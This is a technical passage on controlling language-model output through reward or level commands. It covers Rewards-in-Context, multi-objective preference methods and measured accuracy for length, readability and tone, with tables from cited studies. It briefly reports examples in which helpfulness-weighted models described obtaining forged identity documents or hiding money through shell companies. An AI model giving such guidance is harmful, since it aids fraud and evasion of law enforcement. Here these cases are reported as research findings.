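The full theorem allows a separate scale factor for each reward, which Yang and colleagues set to 1 here. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and p = 2, the denominator is √(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.762, so z₁ = 0.92 and z₂ = 0.39. The last step is to invert the response curve φ to find the command that should produce each z. Yang and colleagues assume it is a straight line, so on a range from −4 to 4 the command is 8z − 4, or about 3.4 and −0.8.

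The obvious conversion would use z₁ = 0.7 and z₂ = 0.3. This point lies well inside the quarter circle, because 0.7² + 0.3² is only 0.58. Both requested rewards are therefore lower than the assumed trade-off allows.

As p grows, the quarter circle approaches a square, in which the two goals don't conflict. For a square, the exact solution is to command the maximum of both rewards, whatever their weights. That would leave the user with no control, so Yang and colleagues adjusted it. With N rewards, any reward whose weight is at least 1/N is set to its maximum, and a reward with a smaller weight w is set to a fraction N × w of the way up its range. They used this version in their main experiments. The table gives the commands for two rewards under each conversion.

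| Weights | Proportional | p = 2 | Adjusted p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.6 and −1.6 | 3.4 and −0.8 | 4 and 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4 and 4 |

### Why command a score the model can't reach?

To give a good compromise to a user who weights the two goals equally, RiC's main version commands a score of 4 on both, although the rewards conflict and a 4 on even one is extremely rare. This makes sense only if the numbers are a way to push the model toward good trade-offs.

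The theory doesn't require accurate commands either. Because φ rescales achieved rewards to between 0 and 1, the theory's straight-line assumption holds equally for a model whose scores rise from −4 to 4 across the range of commands and for one whose scores rise only from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues also chose φ and p instead of measuring them. Anyone who wanted accurate levels would first have to measure the curve, as with Quark's tokens.

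The results for p = 2 and p = ∞ were very similar, even though the equal-weight commands were 1.7 for each reward with p = 2 and 4 with p = ∞. If the model could have matched both pairs of commands, p = ∞ would have produced much higher scores on both rewards. The similarity suggests that both pairs were higher than the model could achieve, and that increasing the commands above some point changes little.

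The evaluation measures how close the average rewards come to the *Pareto front*, the set of results where one reward can't rise without another falling. It doesn't penalize a model for missing the commanded rewards. A model prompted for rewards of 4 and 4 that achieves 0.8 and 0.5 does well if no other method achieves more of both.

### Results and cost

Yang and colleagues compared RiC with two methods based on reinforcement learning. Multi-objective RLHF trains a separate model for each set of weights, using the weighted sum of the rewards. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward and then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. RiC gave better trade-offs than either method on assistant conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 2,000 test prompts per task. The second training stage improved the results, mainly because of the new responses. The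 filter helped only a little.

RiC was also much cheaper. These are the costs for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five sets of weights | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 622.7 |
| RiC, first stage only | 1 | 54.0 |
| RiC, one round of new responses | 1 | 103.6 |
| RiC, two rounds of new responses | 1 | 153.2 |

RiC with two rounds used 10.4% of the GPU hours of multi-objective RLHF, which is the source of the claim that it needs about 10%. That figure depends on the choice of five sets of weights, because multi-objective RLHF trains a separate model for each set. Each model took about 295 GPU hours, so a developer who needed only one balance of goals would save about half the GPU hours by using RiC.

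The quality advantage is less certain because the same reward models labeled the training data and scored the final responses. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) later compared RiC with a new method that puts the weights themselves in the prompt, training Google's PaLM 2 models with roughly equal computing budgets. The new method gave better trade-offs than RiC on similar assistant and summary tasks. RiC's results spread out along the front early in training but then stopped improving. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be a limit of supervised finetuning.

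### Commands that can't be met together

As with SteerLM's attributes, two commands that are reasonable alone can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose two normalized rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.6. Among responses that score 2 on the first, the second averages −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A score of 2 on the second is therefore four standard deviations above the average for these responses, and about one in 30,000 of them would reach it. If the rewards were independent, about one in 44 would.

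Whether an answer can be both helpful and harmless also depends on the prompt. An answer to a question about candle wax can easily be both, but in one of RiC's test conversations, a person wants to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. The model explained which forged documents to obtain when all the weight was on helpfulness, and replied that it didn't understand the question when all the weight was on harmlessness. At equal weights, with both commands at their maximum, it gave ordinary advice about applying for a job and providing proof of identity. That answer avoids the worst of the request without refusing it, but it isn't what the person asked for. RiC converts weights to commands in the same way for every prompt, and Yang and colleagues mention conversions that take account of the context as future work.

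Rewards that usually rise together cause the opposite problem. With a correlation of 0.6, a command for 2 on one reward and −2 on the other is as hard to meet as the earlier command for 2 on both. Yang and colleagues tested two reward models with this correlation, as well as summary length and reading difficulty, which had a correlation of 0.35. RiC performed poorly on both pairs. The researchers suggest that the model learned the correlation and mostly followed one reward while ignoring the other.

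### A weight is not a level

Most later methods for several goals let the user specify weights, without converting them to reward levels. For each training prompt, Gupta and colleagues pick random weights, write them in the input and have the model produce two responses. The response with the higher weighted sum of rewards is labeled as preferred. They then train the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

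Directional preference alignment, the method from Wang and colleagues' *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, represents the user's preference as a direction, a list of numbers whose squares add up to one. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), *Meta-Aligner* (2026) and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) all combine the rewards into a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one.

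A weight in these methods sets how much one reward is worth compared with another, and more of either is always better, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't request half of the possible reward. The level that results depends on the trade-off between the rewards. On the quarter circle above, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 lead to rewards of 0.92 and 0.39. On a straight-line trade-off, the same weights lead to 1 and 0. Suppose a fisherman divides his day between gathering wood and fishing, and his reward for each is the share of the day he spends on it. With a weight of 0.7 on wood, every hour moved from fishing to wood raises the weighted sum, so he should gather wood all day. With a weight of 0.4 on wood, he should only fish, and no weight makes a 70–30 split the single best plan.

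He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, ran a simulated version of this task. Programs trained on the weighted sum ended up with results dominated by one of the two rewards. The researchers' own method, Multi-Objective Control, came close to the requested proportions because it treats the user's numbers as both weights and targets. For a preference vector p, it maximizes

c₁ × (weighted RLHF objective) − c₂ × max(0, squared error between average rewards and p − tolerance)

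The algorithm recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training so that a step toward one aim does not undo the other. Unlike a weighted sum, the second term penalizes rewards above the target as well as below it. But it compares p with rewards averaged over many prompts, so individual responses can still score above or below the target. The entries of p must also sum to one, so a user can request 0.7 and 0.3 but not 0.2 and 0.2. For language models, He and colleagues report that their method outperformed RiC and that rewards rose consistently with the user's preferences. This is again better evidence that rewards follow the order of the requests than that they match the requested values.

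### Training toward a commanded level

In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) let users command levels from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and leave any of them unset. They first finetuned a seven-billion-parameter model on responses with their scores in the prompt. They then trained it on pairs of responses, ranking each pair by a weighted sum over the three goals. The sum uses a goal's score if the goal has no command, and −λ × |score − command| if it has one, so a response can lose because its helpfulness score is above the commanded level.

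The model can still learn to prefer a response that misses the command if that response scores high enough on another goal. Suppose a user commands helpfulness 3 and leaves harmlessness unset, both goals have ω = 0.5, and λ is 0.4, a value that Guo and colleagues found to work well. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness gets a total of 2.0. One that scores 5 and 4 gets 1.6, so the model learns to prefer the response that matches the command. But one that scores 5 and 5 gets 2.1, the highest total of the three, even though it misses the command by two points. A larger λ would prevent this. In Guo and colleagues' tests, raising λ made the model follow commands better, but beyond a certain point it reduced the quality of the responses.

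The method also doesn't remove conflicts between goals. GPT-4 scored the model from 1 to 10 on a separate test for each goal, with one goal commanded at its top level each time:

| Command | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69, compared with 6.71 for the best alternative trained on the same data. They averaged the best score in each column, so the figure reflects the results for a user who knows which goal each prompt calls for and changes the command accordingly. No single command in the table beats that alternative.

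Commanding several goals at once can work better when the scorer's definitions allow one answer to meet them all. When asked how to hide money from the police, the model listed methods such as shell companies if helpfulness and honesty were both set to 5. With harmlessness also set to 5, it advised against hiding money and suggested legal ways to protect savings. GPT-4 judged that answer helpful, honest and harmless because it counted the legal alternatives as help.

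## How is accuracy at intermediate levels measured, and what do tests show?

Commanding a higher level usually raises the level of the text, but often by much more or less than requested. Models follow commands for length most accurately, at least on tasks like those in training, while reading difficulty and tone can be far off. Most of these tests use ordinary models that are prompted or steered during generation. Only the few that use models trained on text labeled with levels provide direct evidence about reward-conditioned training.

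### Measuring two invented models

Suppose two models each write two responses at every commanded level from 1 to 5, and an error-free scorer rates the responses on the same scale.

| Commanded level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2, 3.4 | 1.0, 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.5, 3.7 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.8, 4.0 | 3.1, 3.9 |
| 4 | 4.1, 4.3 | 3.0, 3.8 |
| 5 | 4.4, 4.6 | 4.6, 5.0 |

These are the usual measures:

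- *Rank correlation* compares the order of the commands with the order of the average scores. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of levels and d is the difference between a level's two ranks. Model B's averages for levels 3 and 4 (3.5 and 3.4) are in the wrong order, so its rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.
- *Slope and offset* describe the straight line that best fits the response curve: achieved level = offset + slope × commanded level.
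- *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a response's score and its command, whether the score is too high or too low.
- *Root mean squared error* squares those distances, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large misses more weight.
- *Share within a tolerance* is the fraction of responses that land within a chosen distance of the command, here 0.5.
- *Spread* is the standard deviation of the scores at one command, here averaged over the five commands.

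| Measure | Model A | Model B | Perfect control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Slope | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Offset | 3.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.34 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Share within 0.5 | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

Model A has a perfect rank correlation, but its responses miss the commanded level by 1.1 points on average. A model that always wrote text scoring 3 would miss by 1.2, so Model A's control is almost no use to someone who wants a particular level. Model B puts two levels in the wrong order and its scores vary three times as much as Model A's, but most of its responses score close to the commanded level.

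Model B's overshoots and undershoots cancel exactly across the commanded levels, so its average signed error is zero. Squaring the errors prevents this cancellation. At any one commanded level, the mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation. For Model B at level 4, that is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

None of these measures would show that a model made a text longer while making it more formal. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes measuring both unwanted changes and the error against a requested value at the same strength of control. Its protocol is for activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it generates text.

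### Removing the scorer's mistakes

With a real scorer, the measured miss has two parts:

measured score − command = (true level − command) + (measured score − true level)

The measured error includes both the model's error and the scorer's. If the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a model that met every command exactly would still show a mean absolute error of 0.4. Automatic judges differ even when one is trained to imitate the other. Castillo and colleagues trained a small judge on a larger one's ratings, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.875 on new text.

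A short program can compute some properties of a text, such as its word count, without error. If a user asks for 300 words and gets 340, the extra 40 are entirely the model's mistake. Readability formulas are also exact in that they always give the same passage the same school grade, even if people would find it easier or harder than that grade suggests. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) used only rule-based scores so that a scorer's mistakes would not be mistaken for the model's.

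### How closely do models match a length?

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models write passages with a target length of 300 or 600 words. The passages missed the target by 7.5% to 11.9% on average. The setup made the target easier to hit, because the system requested up to 40% more words than the target at the easier reading levels, where early trials had come out too short. It also retried when a passage fell outside 90% to 120% of the target, and the models needed about two attempts each.

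Training can teach a model to control length directly. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. Each training prompt ended with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

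Missing the commanded length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so a correct answer with that error still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. The command is part of the input, as in reward-conditioned training, but this method also penalizes misses during training. The results show how accurate a model can become when trained with this penalty.

The researchers tested four targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, then repeated the measurements after 500 more training steps.

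| Questions | Error of the average length | Root mean squared error | Same, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, as in training | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% and 10.0% |
| Other reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% and 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% and 33.5% |

The 3% figure compares the average length with the target, so responses that are too long offset those that are too short. The 18.4% figure is closer to the error a user would see on a single math problem, about 370 tokens for a 2,000-token target. On general knowledge questions the two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that most responses missed in the same direction. Aggarwal and Welleck found the largest errors on these questions at long targets, and think they mostly don't need extended reasoning. The extra training made the lengths more accurate but slightly lowered the model's performance at long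 targets.

Later work has changed what the user commands. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of training with five fixed budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, so a request for 3,000 tokens would fall between the levels the model was trained on. *e1* (2025) uses an effort parameter instead of a token count. When a large length penalty replaced the paper's own reward, the parameter still changed the amount of reasoning, but only within a narrow range below 2,000 tokens.

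### Prompting for a reading level

In Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues' test, passages also had to match one of five difficulty levels. Each level was a band of US school grades, and a passage's grade was the average of four readability formulas. Only 21% to 32% of passages fell in the requested band, although their lengths were roughly right.

The errors followed a pattern that all three models shared:

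| Level | Middle of the requested band | Error | Implied grade of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.7 to 3.2 too easy | 4 to 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.7 to 3.2 too easy | 6 to 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 5.5 to 6.7 too hard | 17 to 18 |
| 4 | 13 | 8.6 to 11.6 too hard | 22 to 25 |
| 5 | 17 | 8.6 to 11.6 too hard | 26 to 29 |

This response curve is too steep, whereas Model A's is too flat. The requested grades span 10 points, while the grades of the texts span more than 20. About half of that increase comes between levels 2 and 3, where the request rises by only two grades, so no level produced text at grade 11. The measured grade still rises with every level. Each model wrote only about eight passages per level, but the errors in the upper half are too large to be noise. Some of the gap may come from an unclear definition of "level 3", which a better prompt could clarify.

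The researchers then tested two of these models and a new one, DeepSeek-V3.2, in an editing loop. A program measured a passage's grade, asked the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and kept an edit only if it moved the grade toward the band and preserved the names, numbers and keywords. Between 92.5% and 98.8% of passages reached their band, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. Because the loop edits until the formula gives the right grade, this shows that the models can meet the formula's target in this loop, but not whether people would find the passages suitably difficult. The starting points also differed, since the loop revised existing passages and the single prompts produced new ones.

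### Missing the target and changing something else

Chang and colleagues tested models on requests that involve several properties at once. They asked the models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, excerpts from novels and plot summaries. Each text is a point in a *goal-space* with four coordinates: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The researchers rescaled each coordinate so that the middle 95% of their source texts runs from 0 to 1.

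The *steering error* is the straight-line distance from the rewritten text to the requested target point. It has two parts. *Miscalibration* is how far the text overshoots or undershoots the target along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The *side effect* is the movement perpendicular to that direction, divided by the total movement.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.7. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model made three quarters of the requested change. The side effect is 0.2/√(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.55, because the text moved 0.36 in total, with an unrequested shift of 0.2 in formality.

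The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four properties. The researchers prompted models from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families with instructions such as "make this slightly more formal". They grouped targets and results into the same coarse steps as the wording, so that models would not lose points over the exact meaning of "slightly".

Random levels would give a median steering error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects barely improved. The best median was 0.718, which means a rewrite moves slightly farther in unrequested directions than in the requested one.

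Steering is inaccurate partly because models change some properties together. When asked only for harder text, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, although the formulas that measure them allow both.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty. This test was simpler because it involved only two properties, difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. The figures are averages over 1,024 requests.

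| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 responses, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error cut the distance to the target by 60%, almost entirely by improving calibration. Before training, the model's miscalibration was 0.986, about what it would get by returning every text unchanged, and it copied the source in 13% of cases. Copying produces no side effects, so the model's low initial side-effect figure of 0.147 partly reflects how little it changed the texts.

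Chang and colleagues also report that training almost removed the gap in average side effect between requests that fit the usual correlation and requests that oppose it. The gap closed mainly because the average rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for the easier requests, which fit the correlation. For requests that oppose it, the average fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Tone and style, scored by other models

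No formula can measure anger or friendliness, so tests of such attributes use a language model as judge. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, with ten levels for each of five attributes (anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness) and 1,500 open-ended questions. GPT-4 picked the more intense response from each pair, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A difference of 100 points means the judge would pick the higher-rated response 64% of the time. For conciseness, the researchers counted words instead.

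The benchmark compares prompting with activation steering. The errors below appear to be measured in levels, and each is the average of the figures for the five attributes.

| Model | Prompting | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.96 | 1.72 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.96 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.32 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | not tested |

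Prompting was more accurate than the other method for both Llama models and about as accurate for Mistral. Within the Llama family, model size made no consistent difference to accuracy. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but it also judged the outputs.

These errors measure how far the average rating at each level is from the ideal rating, so they leave out the variation between responses. For anger, GPT-4's averages were off by 0.51 levels, but its responses to a single command had a standard deviation of 1.03. The root mean squared error of a single response was therefore at least 1.1 levels.

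The prompting results also depend on careful calibration. For each model and attribute, Zhou, Yao and colleagues tried 20 descriptions and kept the ten that together gave the best results. The best wording for formality level 3 was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4, but a term for neutral for Llama 2 70B. With a fixed set of adverbs from "extremely not" to "extremely", which is closer to what most users would write, GPT-4's error rose from 0.51 to 1.00 for anger and from 0.73 to 1.75 for formality.

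*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* made a similar comparison in 2026 with a newer 8-billion-parameter model. Its steering method, which adjusts token probabilities and not the model's internal activity, had about twice the average slope of numeric prompts. With GPT-5.4 as judge, its slope was steeper on 29 of 35 attributes. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, gave similar averages.

The slope varies widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. Steering raised the slope for anger from 0.17 to 0.81, but lowered it for friendliness from 0.34 to 0.10. For generosity the slope was slightly negative, so commanding a higher level produced slightly less generous text.

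A straight-line fit can also miss the point where an effect levels off. The steering strength ran from −10 at level 1 to 10 at level 7, with level 5 at 3.33. The researchers found that the effect stopped growing at about that strength, so levels 5, 6 and 7 must have produced similar text. They limited the slider in their finished system to strengths from 0 to 3.

The judge is another source of uncertainty, because its ratings agreed only moderately with those of three human raters (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random mistakes by the judge would not change the average slope, but if the judge rarely used the ends of the scale, the slopes of both methods would be flatter.

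### Models trained with levels in the input

Published tests of the main reward-conditioned methods provide little information about how far achieved rewards are from commanded ones. SteerLM's toxicity scores and Quark's ordered tokens show that the commands have an effect, and the Rewards-in-Context plots show achieved scores rising with commanded ones, but none of these tests reports an average error on the command's scale. *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models* (2024) measures such errors for a model finetuned with the values of linguistic features in the input, but then rescales each feature's errors relative to the best and worst results among the methods compared. The rescaled errors can be used to rank the methods, but they don't show how far the text was from the requested value.

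A test by Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, comes closer. The researchers wanted stories for language learners at six levels of English, from beginner (1) to near-native (6). They finetuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 2,000 stories, adding a token for the level after each prompt, and then tested the models at all six levels on 50 new plots. An automatic scorer rated the results. The table gives the mean squared error in levels.

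| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level requested | 3.23 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| Prompt that names the level | 2.76 | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| Prompt with descriptions of all levels and an example | 1.53 | 1.19 | 0.28 |
| Finetuning with level tokens | 0.81 | 0.69 | |
| Finetuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.39 | 0.60 | |

Always writing halfway between levels 3 and 4 would give an error of 2.92, so naming the level in a prompt achieved almost nothing with Llama. Level tokens reduced the error to 0.81, a typical miss of about 0.9 levels. This is better than every prompt the researchers tried with either small model but much worse than GPT-4. Malik and colleagues say the finetuned models clearly control the level but are out of line with the scorer, so here too the models were better at ordering the levels than at hitting them accurately.

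Unlike reward tokens, these tokens recorded the level that the researchers had requested from GPT-4, which wrote the training stories, whether or not the story reached it. The prompt they used to request the stories had an error of 0.39 in the tests. A model that imitated the stories perfectly would have about the same error, which is roughly half that of the finetuned models. Reward-conditioned training would have labeled each story with its measured score. If those scores were rounded to the nearest level, a perfect learner's error on this scorer would be only about 0.08.

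The reinforcement learning stage penalized the models by the squared difference between the commanded and measured levels. This halved Llama's error to 0.39, matching that of the GPT-4 prompt that had produced the training stories, but helped Mistral much less. Training was unstable, and running it too long made the models produce repetitive or meaningless text.

The scorer is also much less exact than a word count. It is a regression on linguistic features that explains about 80% of the variation in human labels. If the labeled texts were spread evenly over the six levels, its mean squared error against the human labels would be about 0.58, more than the 0.39 that the best finetuned model achieved against the scorer. The model's error against levels assigned by human experts could therefore be larger than 0.39.

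In a small test, 13 volunteers compared pairs of stories and picked the harder one more reliably as the difference in scores grew. Malik and colleagues estimate from this that people would hardly notice an error below about 0.25, or half a level. Their best model's error was 0.15 when it wrote three stories for each request and the scorer selected the one closest to the commanded level.

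## Why do models miss the commanded level, and what reduces the error?

Noisy labels pull the output of even a perfectly trained model toward common responses. Real models also miss the commanded level because the reward token doesn't affect their output, because the training data has too few examples of that level, or because the same number stands for different quality on different prompts. Some remedies address one of these causes, while others correct the output whatever the cause but require extra computation or training.

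### Ignoring the reward token

For each token, a transformer uses *attention* to weight and combine information from the tokens before it. The weights sum to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the rest. Tanaka and colleagues examined the first attention layer of a Decision Transformer that controls a simulated four-legged robot. When choosing an action, the model gave most of its attention to tokens describing the robot's state and very little to tokens stating the return it still had to collect. It kept earning reward at a steady rate after reaching its target, and it far exceeded every target return in the test.

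The redesigned model, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, separates the returns from the states and actions. One added layer attends only to the returns. Another component uses the current return to scale and shift the model's internal representation of each state and action. Each component reduced the error on its own, but the second had the larger effect.

The tests used simulated robots (MuJoCo) and Atari games. For each dataset, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced target returns, leaving out the extremes of the training data, and scaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. Each row of the table averages the absolute errors over four tasks.

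| Training data | Decision Transformer | Redesigned model |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, recorded while an agent was learning | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| MuJoCo, from a partly trained agent and an expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| MuJoCo, from a partly trained agent only | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| Atari | 67.2 | 21.0 |

A program that ignored the command and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6. The ordinary Decision Transformer did no better than that in the third row and much worse on Atari, mainly because of one game, Qbert.

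According to the paper's results section, the redesign cut the error by 44.6% on MuJoCo and 65.5% on Atari, and the errors in the table fell by 45% and 69%. The introduction lists the reductions as 54.9% and 34.4%, but these are probably the shares of the error that remained. The 34.4% for Atari can't be the average reduction, because the error fell by at least 45% in every game.

The redesign barely helped on one running task, HalfCheetah with data from a partly trained agent, where the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Yang and Zhang (2026) compared several variants of the Decision Transformer in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* and still found large gaps between target and actual returns. On HalfCheetah, actual returns hardly changed with the target. Yang and Zhang also found that methods that train the model toward high-value actions tend to produce high returns whatever the target.

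These are control and game tasks, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for text. The redesigned model adjusts its behavior as the remaining return approaches zero. A language model can't do this because its command stays the same throughout the response. In a long response, the reward token may also be thousands of tokens before the one being generated.

Text models may also ignore the token because it barely improves their predictions. Castillo and colleagues show that a label can lower the loss only by the amount of information it adds to the preceding text. That amount can't exceed the label's entropy. If 95% of the responses to a prompt have the same label, the entropy is 0.20, so over a 200-token response the label can lower the loss by at most 0.001 per token. With five equally common labels, the limit is 1.61 for the response, or 0.008 per token.

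Castillo and colleagues splice their training text so that earlier passages are a poorer guide to later ones, which makes their labels more useful. A developer using reward tokens could similarly include several responses to each prompt, with different scores. The model then can't predict which response comes next from the prompt alone, so it has to use the token. Zhou and Levine's robot models improved in much the same way when trained on several actions for each situation.

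### Too few examples of the requested level

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 responses and that their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number of responses close to each command falls quickly:

| Command | Responses within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 800 |
| 1 | about 480 |
| 2 | about 110 |
| 3 | about 9 |

With data like these, middle commands have the most training examples and the highest commands have the fewest. In HelpSteer2, however, most coherence ratings are near the top of the scale, so a coherence command of 2 is 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

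One remedy is to train more often on the rare levels. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sorted recorded attempts at simulated tasks into bands by return and sampled each band with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−|r − r_max| / κ)

Here f is the band's share of the data, r is its average return, r_max is the highest return in the data, and λ and κ are constants. With λ = 0.01, the first factor is 0.91 for a band with 10% of the data and 0.09 for a band with 0.1%. With the first factor alone, the program would train on the common band ten times as often as the rare one, instead of a hundred times. The exponential factor favors high returns, as the researchers intended. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives more weight to attempts with high returns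 and low costs. A developer who wants accuracy at every level could use the first factor alone.

Rebalancing by label can help a real model learn a rare level, but it can't undo the shrinkage from noisy labels. It multiplies the weight of every response with a given label by the same amount, so the relative frequencies of those responses stay the same, and an ideal model should still write the same responses for a given prompt and command. Repeating nine examples a hundred times adds no new information, and the model may memorize them.

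Generating new responses can help with both problems. If a developer commands a rare level, scores the results and adds those that reach it to the training data, the level becomes more common in the base distribution, and noisy labels then cause less shrinkage. Quark and Rewards-in-Context generate new responses, but mostly near the top of the scale. Doing the same at every level would require generating and scoring many more responses.

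The training data contains no examples for a command above its highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training objective doesn't constrain what a model does when the commanded return is far above those in the data. Nguyen and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the type of network. On a walking task where most attempts in the data had low returns, a simple network's performance dropped quickly once the command passed a certain point, while the Decision Transformer kept performing well.

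Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was protected because it could ignore an unfamiliar return token. To test this, they merged each return with the robot's state into a single token. The modified transformer's performance depended strongly on the command and deteriorated quickly when the command was out of range. Making a model rely on its reward token can therefore make unreasonable commands more damaging.

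Their remedy for the simple network was to take roughly the top 5% of attempts, raise the return labels above anything in the data, and train the network to take nearly the same actions as before. When the commanded return is too high, the network still can't reach it, but it now produces something close to the best known behavior instead of failing badly. Together with rebalancing, this improved the network's performance by 18% on a set of movement tasks.

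There is little direct evidence about how language models respond to commands outside the range of their training scores. In Rewards-in-Context, the response to very high commands seemed to level off and did not collapse. A developer could also reject out-of-range commands.

Some levels inside the range may still be impossible for a particular prompt. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a target feasible only if some available action has a value arbitrarily close to it, because there can be gaps between attainable values. For example, if someone asks a model what 7 times 8 is and wants only a number, the answer is either right or wrong, so perhaps no answer deserves a score halfway between.

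### The same number on different prompts

Standard reward models, known as *Bradley–Terry* models, learn only from the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding any number f(x) to every reward for prompt x leaves that difference unchanged:

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

This offset f(x) can therefore differ between prompts, as Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2*.

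In the following invented example, the reward model adds 2 to the human rating on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second.

| Prompt | Response | Human rating, 0–4 | Pairwise reward | Rank for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | Weak | 2 | 4 | Lowest |
| | Fair | 3 | 5 | Middle |
| | Strong | 4 | 6 | Highest |
| Why does time slow down near a black hole? | Weak | 1 | 0 | Lowest |
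| | Fair | 2 | 1 | Middle |
| | Strong | 3 | 2 | Highest |

On both prompts, the reward model correctly predicts that about 73% of people prefer each response to the one below it. But the weak answer about eggs has a reward of 4, while the strong answer about black holes has a reward of 2. A user who commands 4 will get the weak egg recipe, and no answer about black holes in the table has that reward.

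A response curve measured with the same reward model won't show this problem. The language model sees the prompt, so it can learn what quality earns a reward of 4 on each kind of question and match every feasible command exactly. Normalizing rewards over the whole dataset, as Rewards-in-Context does, doesn't remove the differences between prompts.

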